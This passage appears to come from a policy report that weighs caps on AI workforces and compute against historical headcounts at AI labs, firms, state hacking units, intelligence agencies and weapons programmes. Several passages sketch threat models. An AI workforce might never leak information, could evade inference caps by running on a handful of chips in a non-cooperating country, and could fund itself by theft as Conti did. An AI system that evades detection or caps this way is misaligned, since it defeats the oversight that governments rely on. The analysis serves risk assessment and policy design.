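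Skill matters as much as numbers. Dario Amodei likes to say that "talent density beats talent mass", and the labs' pay suggests that they believe it. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta hired with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. These sums are so large partly because the companies pay much of the money in shares, which have soared in value. Still, companies would not offer this much for people they could easily replace with a larger number of ordinary engineers. A cap of 5,000 AI workers would allow much less than a lab can do if the workers have ordinary ability, but a cap of 500 may allow more if they are all copies of an AI as good as the best researchers.

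### Computing power for experiments

A lab's researchers also need computers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on staff. Much of that computing served customers, so the ratio for research alone may be quite different. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the share filing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI says computing power limits its research and that this limit may tighten as other bottlenecks ease. A few hundred AIs with the skills of brilliant researchers, but no chips beyond those they run on, could write plans and code but could not train a frontier model.

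This mostly helps anyone designing a cap, because the same rules could limit both the AI workers and the chips for their experiments. Aguirre's proposal would limit both through its training ceiling and its controls on large clusters. But researchers can test many ideas on small models first, so a lab-sized AI workforce could probably still find better training methods under such limits.

Partial restrictions may also just shift work to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI confined experiments on its Astra model to more secure computers after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, and total use hardly changed.

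The AI labs are the only reference organisations whose owners openly plan to automate the work that makes them benchmarks, so a cap designer does not have to assume a malicious actor. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It judges that it has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Whether that feedback would accelerate progress depends on how much extra researchers add.

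### Subsidiaries and contractors

Published headcounts for the same lab differ severalfold, usually because they describe different legal entities. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?*, a page by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, gives 464 employees for December 2025, about a tenth of what journalists reported a few months later. It also gives a 15% fall in staff in 2024 and average pay of $75,500, neither of which is believable for OpenAI as a whole. The figure of 110 people at OpenAI's British subsidiary is a real count, but it covers only one office's worth of staff.

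DeepMind's staff is even harder to count. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a figure of 4,013 for March 2026, well below the 5,600 of a year earlier, perhaps because people who moved from other Google teams still list Google as their employer. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the accounts of DeepMind's British company for 2019 to 2024 give no average number of employees, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff. The accounts show only what DeepMind paid for the staff, which was £1.01 billion in 2024.

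Most staff counts leave out contractors. AI labs buy a great deal of labour from outside firms, whose workers write example answers, grade outputs and set expert problems. The workforce behind a frontier model is therefore larger than the lab's staff, though the extra people mostly do piecework that the core researchers design. xAI put many of its annotators on its own payroll, so it looked larger than a lab that hired the same labour through a supplier.

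### Millions of staff without a threat

The largest companies show that size on its own is not dangerous. Walmart had about 2.1 million employees, according to its annual report for the year to January 2025. Epoch AI used the same number for the world's largest employer in a comparison with its figure of 7 million digital workers, although some defence ministries employ more people than any company. Amazon reported about 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, excluding contractors such as the drivers who deliver its parcels for independent local firms. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones, went from nearly 900,000 employees in 2020 to little more than 600,000 in 2023, while its revenue rose.

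None of these companies threatens a state. Most of their employees serve customers, move goods or assemble devices, which they can do only where the shops, warehouses and factories are. If Walmart's managers ordered the whole staff to break into a foreign government's networks, very few would know how to start.

Walmart is therefore an easy test of the argument from headcount, which is about skilled labour. Consulting and software-services firms are a harder test. Accenture had almost 780,000 employees in August 2025, and Tata Consultancy Services had about 600,000 that March. Most of their staff work at computers, many as programmers. Each firm has several times the 100,000 workers that the brain-based conversion gives for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Both have governments as customers, and neither is widely regarded as a danger to them.

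Even a very large skilled workforce can be harmless, but for reasons that may not apply to a fleet of AI agents under one command. Accenture's staff work on thousands of unrelated contracts for clients who check the results. Retraining them for a single project would take years, and many would resign or tell a journalist if the project were a cyberattack.

At least one company in history was dangerous because of its size. The East India Company, a British trading firm, had an army of about 260,000 in 1803 and conquered much of India with it. It differed from Walmart in its mix of jobs, which a total headcount does not show.

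### Small firms that hold chokepoints

Some companies much smaller than Walmart have far more influence over other countries. At the end of 2024, the Dutch machine maker ASML had about 44,000 employees and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had more than 80,000. The chip designer Nvidia had about 36,000 in January 2025, with 27,100 in research and development and 8,900 in sales, operations and administration, according to its annual report. Together the three employ less than a tenth as many people as Walmart, but AI development around the world would slow sharply if any one of them stopped deliveries.

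A group of 44,000 AI engineers would not necessarily be able to do what ASML does, because a headcount for a single year leaves out past work and outside suppliers. ASML and its partners spent roughly two decades developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique behind its most advanced machines, before chipmakers could use it in mass production. ASML still depends on specialised suppliers such as the German optics maker Zeiss, whose mirrors nobody else can make to the required precision. TSMC's position also depends on factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. New workers, human or artificial, would need time and physical equipment to catch up with either company.

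Governments also decide much of what these companies may do with their position. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States restricts which Nvidia chips can go there, although both companies wanted the sales. The state that licenses ASML's exports therefore controls the use of a chokepoint that the company's 44,000 people built, and ASML has little freedom to use it against anyone.

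## Government records and leaks: cyber units and intelligence agencies

State cyber units are among the most useful benchmarks for an AI workforce, because almost all of their work happens at a computer and can seriously harm another country. Unlike companies, which tell investors how many people they employ, most secret services prefer to hide their size, because a rival that knows how big a hacking unit is can estimate how many targets it can handle at once. The published numbers come from auditors, parliamentary witnesses, rival governments, prosecutors and leakers, and some of these sources are much more reliable than others.

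### How outsiders learn the numbers

Audits give the most careful counts. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, puts the US military's cyber staff at 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors at the end of 2024. The Pentagon had no ready way to identify these people, so the auditors sent questions to 134 organisations and discovered another 360 organisations in the process. Their count still excludes about 3,000 posts for sailors who maintain ships' networks, as well as special operations forces, whose numbers are classified. Estimates of foreign cyber forces must be very rough, since even the US government struggles to count its own.

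Leaked intelligence budgets are also reliable. The United States publishes its total intelligence spending but not each agency's staff numbers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave The Washington Post that year's classified budget request, which included them. Officials had written it for Congress, so they had no need to impress the public. But it covers only one year, and nothing as detailed has become public since.

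Ministers sometimes confirm staff numbers but more often decline to. In 2025 a member of parliament asked how many people work for Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out hacking operations for the government. The Ministry of Defence replied only that defence and the intelligence agencies supply roughly equal shares of the staff (*National Cyber Force*, 2025).

Some estimates come from an adversary. South Korea raised its estimate of the North's cyber staff from 3,000 to 6,000 in January 2015, according to the news report *South Korea* (2015). The doubling probably owed more to better intelligence or a wider definition than to recruitment. Later South Korean defence white papers gave a figure of 6,800, and in October 2024 the South's cyber command told parliament that the North had about 8,400 hackers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates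 attacks on S. Korea* (2024). South Korea knows the North better than almost anyone else, but a military command that depends on parliament for money also has a reason to choose a high estimate.

Victims also have a motive to overstate how many people worked on an attack, because a breach is less embarrassing when the attacker is large. After Russian hackers got into US government agencies through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attack. Microsoft was itself a victim, and Smith did not publish a method that others could check.

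Prosecutors have to be more careful, since they may have to prove what they allege. An indictment can be excellent evidence that particular officers belonged to a unit, but it gives only a minimum for the unit's size.

Researchers can also learn about a unit from open sources. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025), a study of China's main military hacking organisation, draws on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other public material. Costello identified the organisation's bases, the numbers that designate many of its units and even street addresses, but wrote that "specific numbers are difficult to come by". *The Israeli Unit 8200* (Cordey, 2019) warns that information from open sources can never be guaranteed to be true.

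Several of the best figures are public only because an insider disclosed them without permission. AI agents might never do this. If so, outsiders would know even less about a secret AI workforce than about a secret human one, and would have to estimate its size from the chips and electricity it uses.

### The American and Chinese forces

US Cyber Command's main operational body, the Cyber Mission Force, had 133 teams and around 6,200 people in 2018, or about 47 per team, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Since 2022 it has had approval for up to 14 more teams, which would bring it to about 6,900 people at the same average size.

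Only a minority of the force targets adversaries. Under the original plan, 27 of the 133 teams were for combat missions and 13 were to pursue hackers who threaten the country. These 40 teams make up 30% of the total, or roughly 1,900 people if all teams were the same size. Another 68 teams protected military networks, and 25 provided analysis and planning for the other teams. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command blocked the internet access of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, according to US officials. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that the command's director gave Congress that figure, but the number of missions is a poor guide to what they achieved.

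Many more Americans work in military cyber operations than belong to these teams. The GAO count includes 14,542 people in organisations aligned with Cyber Command and 45,442 in units that the armed services keep for themselves. About 20,000 of the latter are in Air Force communications squadrons, which set up and maintain networks. So the American cyber force has 6,200, 14,500 or 61,000 people, depending on how much network maintenance one includes.

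The best-known figure for China comes from a US congressional commission, which in 2022 put the Chinese military's cyber troops at up to 60,000, ten times the size of the US Cyber Mission Force, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. The commission seems to have compared a broad count of Chinese forces with a narrow count of American ones, and the two forces are about the same size when both are counted broadly.

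China does appear to assign more of its people to attack. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, sorted military cyber units by role. It found that 18.2% of China's forces and 2.8% of America's focused on "effects", which means disrupting or destroying an opponent's systems, as Pomerleau reported in *Russia and China devote more cyber forces to offensive operations than US* (2022). About half of each force gathered intelligence. If these shares apply to the broad counts, China has

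60,000 × 18.2% ≈ 11,000

people in such units and the United States about 1,700. The American result is close to the 1,900 derived from the team plan, though the two use different definitions. The IISS shares for Russia add up to more than 160%, so some units must count towards several roles, and the other countries' shares may have the same problem.

China has more attackers than the United States, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) cites two major studies that ranked the United States ahead in cyber capability. Some experts consider the two countries equals. The commission cautions that any ranking is uncertain, because states hide their abilities and the public learns of only a fraction of their operations.

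Very few people have been named in China's best-documented military hacking operation. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of a Chinese army research institute with breaking into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans. Costello traces their office to what is now the Cyberspace Force. He thinks Chinese military hacking has improved greatly over the past decade, probably in large part because of a reorganisation. Before the reorganisation, each branch of the military found its own software flaws and built its own tools. Afterwards the branches could share them, so every operation took fewer resources. Copies of an AI model could share tools from the start, so an AI workforce might get this benefit without having to reorganise first.

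### Israel, North Korea and Britain

Israel's Unit 8200 intercepts communications, breaks codes and hacks. Cordey puts it at 5,000 or more people on active duty in 2019. Cohen and Freilich's *Israel* (2024) gives a reported figure of up to 10,000, compared with about 40,000 for the NSA. Nobody outside knows how many of Unit 8200's members hack rather than listen, translate or maintain equipment. In 2018 the Israeli military credited the unit with helping to foil an Islamic State plot to bomb an airliner leaving Australia.

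Israel achieves a lot with these numbers because it can choose recruits from almost an entire generation. Military service is compulsory, and the army searches high schools for talent long before students enlist. Cohen and Freilich believe that in this field "just a few geniuses can make all the difference".

In 1973 Unit 8200's predecessor detected Syrian bridging tanks moving towards the front and aircraft at exposed airfields, yet gave the army only a few hours' warning of the Yom Kippur War. An official inquiry blamed a fixed belief that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force. In 2023 a Unit 8200 analyst warned that Hamas was rehearsing a detailed invasion plan, but a more senior officer dismissed the warning. More listeners would not have prevented either failure, because the evidence had already been collected and the people who read it misjudged it.

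North Korea uses its hackers to raise money as well as to spy. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. It was one of the largest thefts ever. South Korea's figure of 8,400 hackers does not separate those who can carry out such a theft from those who send simple phishing emails. The South's military said the North had mounted over 10,000 attacks on it by late October 2024. That is little more than one attack per hacker, so the total must leave out much of what they do.

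South Korea struggles to retain its military hackers, a problem North Korea avoids because its hackers cannot resign. Of 104 South Korean cyber officers commissioned between 2016 and 2019, 89 chose not to stay in the military long term, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (2026). An AI workforce would not lose experience through departures, but its operator would have to make sure that a new model kept the old one's skills.

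Britain's figure of 3,000 is a target, though people sometimes mistake it for a headcount. The Star's *Britain to create 2,000-strong cyber force to tackle Russia threat* (2018) reported that the government planned an offensive cyber force of up to 2,000 people, nearly four times the existing number, which implies roughly 500 at the time. Steed's *The National Cyber Force* (2021) noted the hope of reaching 3,000 within a decade. In 2025 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, still described the force as understaffed.

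Even a force of 3,000 would have fewer than 3,000 hackers. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), Andrew Dwyer of Royal Holloway, University of London, said that the total also has to cover administration, checks on operations and tool development. He said the force's work included helping the police against cybercriminals and supporting the evacuation of Afghanistan. Tim Stevens of King's College London added that British law does not let the force attack other countries' civilian infrastructure, so its quiet record reflects legal limits as well as its capability.

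### Small teams

In July 2018 US prosecutors charged 12 officers from Units 26165 and 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with stealing and releasing Democratic Party emails during the 2016 presidential election. In October 2020 prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 over several operations, including NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The officers charged were core specialists and a few of their commanders. Their units are certainly larger, but how much larger is not public.

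In February 2024, an anonymous leaker published internal documents from i-Soon, a small contractor that hacked for China's police and Ministry of State Security, according to US prosecutors. The prosecutors, who charged eight of its employees in 2025, said it had more than 100 employees at times and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Most of the staff on leaked lists had degrees from vocational schools, and many complained about low pay. i-Soon therefore did not need exceptionally talented staff for routine intrusions. Its headcount also included managers and salespeople, so the number of hackers was smaller.

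Before the I-SOON leak, security researchers were tracking several hacking groups they believed worked for the Chinese state. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects at least three of them, RedAlpha, RedHotel and Poison Carp, to the company. Anyone who estimated China's hacking workforce by adding up these groups would have counted the same firm three times.

Criminal gangs can be about as large as i-Soon. According to leaked chat logs from 2022, Conti, a mostly Russian-speaking ransomware gang, had between 65 and just over 100 people on its payroll. That spring its attacks crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other government bodies, and the country's new president declared a national emergency.

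The smallest team with a major documented effect may be the one behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most of them attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers had needed about six months, not counting testers and managers. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, another security company, thought that ten people had spent two to three years. The two estimates differ widely in total labour:

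- Symantec: 5 to 10 people × 0.5 years = 2.5 to 5 worker-years
- Schouwenberg: 10 people × 2 to 3 years = 20 to 30 worker-years

Both analysts worked backwards from the code, so they could judge how hard it was to write but not how many people had worked on earlier, failed versions or gathered the intelligence behind it. The effect was also limited, since Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, though experts still disagree about how much time it lost.

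### Intelligence agencies

The budget that Snowden leaked covers about 35,000 people in the NSA and the military codebreaking units that work with it. Cohen and Freilich's figure for the NSA in 2024 is 40,000, which may reflect growth or a difference in who is counted. The documents also show how labour can limit a hacking operation. A programme called GENIE, which broke into foreign networks, had a staff of 1,870, about 5% of the 35,000. In 2011 it had secretly installed software on 68,975 machines, but its staff could make full use of only 8,448. The NSA was already developing an automated system to manage far more machines.

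The NSA had already got into eight times as many machines as its people could exploit. This is some of the best evidence that more workers would let an agency do more. AI agents that could search a machine and judge what was worth taking could have started on the rest without waiting for new access.

The same budget listed 21,575 CIA employees, up from about 17,000 a decade earlier, and press reports in 2025 put the number at around 22,000. The agency's best-known recent success was finding Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, where US forces killed him in 2011. The share of its staff who recruit and run spies is secret. AI could help analysts a great deal, because they do most of their work on paper or at a screen. But a case officer has to win the trust of someone who may risk execution, usually in person.

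GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had about 7,000 staff in the early 2020s, according to the parliamentary committee that oversees it. The number of codebreakers and hackers among them is not public. In 2018 its director said GCHQ had worked with the military to disrupt the Islamic State's propaganda and communications.

Much more is known about GCHQ's predecessor at Bletchley Park, which broke German codes during the Second World War. In January 1945, close to its peak, nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations, about three-quarters of them women. Only a small share were codebreakers in the narrow sense. The section that attacked the German high command's teleprinter cipher ended the war with 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers and about 270 members of the women's naval service, who mostly operated the machines. Codebreakers made up 8% of the section, or 17% if the engineers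 are included.

Bletchley Park's codebreakers depended on its support staff. In October 1941 Alan Turing and three colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that a shortage of clerks was delaying the daily search for naval keys by at least twelve hours. They asked for about twenty untrained clerks, and Churchill ordered his staff to give Bletchley what it needed. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who later wrote the official history, estimated that the codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years, though other historians doubt that the effect can be measured. Ordinary computers would now do nearly all of the clerks' and machine operators' work, so the right benchmark for an AI workforce is closer to Bletchley's several hundred specialists than to its 10,000 staff.

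East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. More than 11,000 of the staff belonged to a guard regiment, while fewer than 5,000 worked in the foreign intelligence service. That service placed a spy, Günter Guillaume, in the office of the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, who resigned after Guillaume's arrest in 1974. At home, the Stasi watched dissidents for decades but could not stop the protests that brought down the government in 1989.

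A lot of the Stasi's labour went into listening to calls, reading letters and writing reports, which AI models can do cheaply. Its informants were friends, colleagues and sometimes spouses of the people they reported on, and software could not have replaced them in 1989. A modern government could get much of the same information from phones and messages. It would need access to the networks, but probably far fewer people than the Stasi had.

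Hacking units are the closest match to what AI agents can do, followed by agencies such as the NSA and GCHQ, which also have to run antennas, cables and satellites. Even hackers sometimes need to be physically near their target. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four GRU officers who had flown from Moscow to The Hague and had a car full of equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

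### How loosely size and effect are linked

| Organisation or team | People | Year | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers of Stuxnet | 5 to 10 | before 2010 | destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Charged officers of GRU Unit 74455 | 6 | 2020 | NotPetya, about $10 billion in damage |
| Conti | 65 to just over 100 | 2022 | national emergency in Costa Rica |
| i-Soon | over 100 | before 2024 | intrusions for Chinese police and intelligence |
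| Cyber Mission Force | 6,200 | 2018 | blocked a Russian propaganda firm |
| North Korean hackers | 8,400 | 2024 | $1.5 billion theft |
| Unit 8200 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 2019–2024 | helped foil an airliner bombing |
| Bletchley Park | nearly 10,000 | 1945 | read German military codes |
| CIA | 21,575 | 2013 | found Osama bin Laden |
| NSA | about 40,000 | 2024 | access to 68,975 machines in 2011 |
| Chinese military cyber troops | up to 60,000 | 2022 | theft of Equifax data |
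| Stasi | 91,000, plus 189,000 informants | 1989 | spy in the chancellor's office |

China's cyber force is at least 6,000 times as large as the team that Symantec estimated was behind Stuxnet, but it is not publicly known to have carried out any sabotage that did as much physical damage. The difference in size is partly due to counting, because Symantec's estimate covers a few programmers on one project, while China's figure includes everyone who supports a permanent force. The public record also omits small teams that achieved nothing and successes that large agencies managed to keep secret.

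Headcount seems to limit how many things an organisation can do at once much more than how bad its worst single attack can be. Ten people wrote a worm that wrecked centrifuges, but a team that size could not have read the traffic of the whole German military or watched 16 million East Germans. GENIE's staff did not have time to deal with all the machines they had already broken into. A limit on the number of AI workers should therefore do more against mass surveillance, or against hacking thousands of networks at the same time, than against one well-chosen attack.

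### What a state gives a small team

These teams may look small only because their headcounts leave out the state support they rely on. Stuxnet's programmers needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant, and American officials later told The New York Times that the government had tested the worm on copies of Iran's centrifuges. The GRU officers have lived safely in Russia since their indictment because Russia does not extradite its citizens. China requires companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within two days, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites experts who expect China's hackers to use some of these flaws. If so, a full headcount for Stuxnet would include spies, engineers and nuclear scientists, and might reach hundreds or thousands.

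The objection is convincing for Stuxnet but less so for other attacks. Conti had no known state budget and no centrifuges to practise on. It paid its staff from ransoms of at least $180 million in 2021, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. It mainly needed a state that would leave it alone, and Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners.

Lapsus$, a loose group that included several British teenagers, broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. British police arrested seven suspects in March 2022, and one of them hacked a video game company while on bail. A handful of teenagers could thus get into some of the world's best-defended companies, but they could not operate for long where police could arrest them.

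An AI system might be able to replace only some of a state's support. It could earn or steal money, as Conti did, and look for software flaws itself instead of relying on a law that forces companies to report them. Detailed knowledge of a secret plant would be much harder to get without spies, and a realistic copy of the plant would be harder still. A small AI workforce without state support could therefore carry out attacks that only need to cause disruption, but probably not precise sabotage of a military target.

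Nobody can arrest a computer program, but the police can seize its servers and arrest the people who operate it. How well this works depends on how much hardware the program needs. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker, a workforce the size of i-Soon would use

100 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s,

which about 3 to 17 H100 chips could supply if they ran at 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Harder work might take many times more. Even so, the machines could fit in an office or a rented corner of a data centre, in a country whose police don't cooperate with others. An inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not affect a system of that size, and neither would the permission scheme that Aguirre proposes for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s.

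## Historical records: staff of wartime and secret weapons projects

Unlike hacking, building nuclear or biological weapons takes laboratories, materials and often factories, so AI agents could do only part of the work. The usual benchmark is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the uranium and plutonium for them.

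### Jobs and people in the Manhattan Project

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the figure from a once-secret personnel report and warned that it counts the jobs filled at one moment, not the people who passed through them. The same report puts total hires at around 610,000 by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these came before the end of the war in August 1945, which is

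485,000 / 125,310 ≈ 3.9

hires for every job at the peak. Some of these may be the same person hired twice. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) gives a total of 500,000 to 600,000 people.

Turnover explains most of the difference. An average of 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month, so a typical stay lasted about five months. At Oak Ridge, the monthly rate was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for workers running the plants. Three-quarters of those who left Hanford's construction jobs resigned, most often because of illness, a move or another job. AI agents would not resign, so the number of jobs is a better benchmark for them than the number of hires.

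Wellerstein's figures also allow a rough estimate of the total labour. He assumed that the contractors had to replace about 17% of the workforce every month. If some 80,000 of the 485,000 were still at work in August 1945, the other 405,000 had left, and

405,000 / 0.17 ≈ 2.4 million worker-months,

or about 200,000 worker-years. Even this leaves out the people who worked for suppliers. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* suggests that they outnumbered the direct staff, but gives no count.

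### From the whole workforce to its scientists

Most of the 125,310 were construction workers. The project's own *Manhattan District History* says the construction force peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944. It puts the staff of the plants and laboratories at 68,928 in May 1945, after most of the construction workers had left. For June 1944, Vincent Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan* (1985), gives 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. These add up to almost exactly the contractors' total, so the 40,500 must include laboratory staff.

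Los Alamos barely shows on the employment chart that Wellerstein reproduces, with a couple of thousand contractor employees at most. By 1945 more than 1,800 soldiers with technical training also worked there, according to the National Academies, bringing the total to about 3,800. Many accounts give 6,000, but that seems to be the town's population, which included children (about one resident in six in mid-1944). The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives the same number for the population. Planners had originally expected the site to need no more than 300 people, so a benchmark for a bomb laboratory based on their estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than ten.

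The project's laboratory in Chicago had 2,008 staff at its peak. Columbia, Berkeley and Oak Ridge each had a laboratory with something over a thousand people, which brings the total to around 9,500. Many of them were machinists, technicians, clerks and guards. At MIT's Radiation Laboratory, a wartime radar project of similar character, about 30% of the staff held scientific or engineering posts. If that share also applied here, the bomb laboratories had

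9,500 × 0.3 ≈ 2,900

scientists and engineers, including about 1,100 at Los Alamos.

| Who counts | People | Share of peak jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by August 1945 | 485,000 | 387% |
| Everyone employed in June 1944 | 125,310 | 100% |
| The same without construction workers | about 40,500 | 32% |
| Laboratory staff | about 9,500 | 8% |
| Scientists and engineers in the laboratories | about 2,900 | 2% |
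| Scientists and engineers at Los Alamos | about 1,100 | 1% |

The figure of 2,900 is too low for a comparison with AI, because much of the skilled mental work took place outside the laboratories. Kellex, the company that designed the largest uranium plant, had about 3,700 employees at its peak, and the chemical company DuPont designed Hanford. Both did a lot of their work at desks and drawing boards. The people who ran the project's contracts, purchasing, accounts and recruitment also did desk work, since the Manhattan District operated much like any other large construction company, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Including the plant designers and planners, there were probably between 5,000 and 10,000 core specialists, at most 8% of the peak workforce.

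Spending followed a similar pattern. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) shows that Los Alamos took 4% of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, and other research and development took another 4%. About 80% went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices, but nearly three-quarters of the money bought buildings and equipment that could keep producing material for more bombs. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

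### Shortages of electricians, machinists and physicists

The project had almost unlimited money but still ran short of people. In 1943 a shortage of labourers at Oak Ridge threatened to delay the work, and recruiters searched six southern states for more. Later the sites needed 2,500 more electricians than ordinary recruiting could find, so the War Department borrowed them from other employers for 90 days at a time. In late 1944 the Army sent out teams, each with an officer, a recruiter and a security agent, to get 190 machinists and toolmakers. Even employers with urgent war work of their own had to give up these craftsmen, whether or not they protested.

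According to the *Manhattan District History*, chemists and physicists were as hard to recruit as the much larger number of workers with common skills. Some of these scientists asked for salaries that officials thought unjustified, and got them because the project "could not succeed without their services". AI agents could have relieved the shortage of scientists, but not the shortage of electricians.

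Secrecy made the labour problem worse because managers could not tell workers why their jobs mattered, which ruled out the usual appeals to stay. Managers also had to house tens of thousands of people in isolated places, where many newcomers disliked the conditions.

New ideas mattered too. Most of the theory behind the bomb was less than 25 years old, and researchers were making discoveries faster than others could absorb them, according to Atomic Archive. But the Soviet bomb programme suggests that ideas were not the main constraint. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos, yet the programme involved about 600,000 people, according to estimates that Wellerstein mentions. That figure includes many prisoners, and a poorer country may have needed more workers for the same job. Still, a few thousand specialists clearly could not have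 done the work alone, even with the American information.

### The Radiation Laboratory

MIT's Radiation Laboratory comes closer to a project made up of skilled mental work. It opened in late 1940 to develop radar using the cavity magnetron, a British invention, and had about 3,900 staff by the summer of 1945. MIT's wartime government research contracts totalled about $117 million, most of it for this laboratory. Its staff designed a long-range navigation system for ships and aircraft and around 100 radar systems, roughly half the radar types American forces used in the war. Allied aircraft carrying its radar helped defeat German submarines in the Atlantic.

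The MIT Radiation Laboratory had about as many people as Los Alamos and could stay that small because others did the manufacturing. Companies such as Raytheon and General Electric already had electronics factories and workers, and industry produced about $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its industry from nothing. A few thousand specialists can therefore have a very large effect if the factories already exist and their owners are willing to make what the specialists design.

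Radar research also involved a lot of physical work. Staff built prototypes by hand, flew with them and travelled to the front to repair them. AI agents could have done much of the theory, circuit design and documentation, but people would still have had to fly with a radar set to find out why it failed at 10,000 feet.

### Secret state programmes after 1945

Biopreparat was the largest known organisation for developing biological weapons. The Soviet government founded it in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and presented it as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Former insiders' accounts suggest that in the late 1980s it employed 30,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 60,000 people in the whole Soviet programme, and that perhaps 9,000 of its staff were scientists and engineers. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, put the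 programme's spending at close to $1 billion in 1990.

Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades and gave the Soviet Union the capacity to produce biological weapons on a large scale, though that capacity was never tested in war. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the programme achieved much less than its size and budget would suggest. Secrecy kept institutes from learning from one another, and managers had reasons to hide failures from Moscow. If she is right, an operator could likewise waste an AI workforce's abilities by dividing it into groups that cannot share information.

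South Africa built six nuclear bombs with a small team and later dismantled them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. David Albright (1994), in *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb*, reports that the state arms company, Armscor, had about 100 people on the project in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on the weapons and 20 built them. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300. De Klerk put the programme's cost at about 800 million rand.

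These counts leave out the far larger staff of the separate state corporation that enriched the uranium. The uranium supply, rather than the number of designers, determined how fast South Africa could build bombs. The country also started three decades after the Manhattan Project, when much of the science was public, and took some 15 years. Its example shows that a few hundred people can design and assemble the bombs if a large industry supplies the material.

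Iraq had far more people than Armscor but never built a bomb. Its secret programme expanded after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Estimates of its staff by 1991 range from about 7,000 to 20,000, and estimates of its cost from $1 billion to $10 billion, partly because only some include factories and construction workers. When the Gulf War stopped the work, Iraq had not produced enough material for a single weapon. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames a weak state that could not supervise its own scientists, who for years promised more than they could deliver. Enrichment plants were again the bottleneck, but Iraq might have finished them sooner with better management.

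### Aum Shinrikyo

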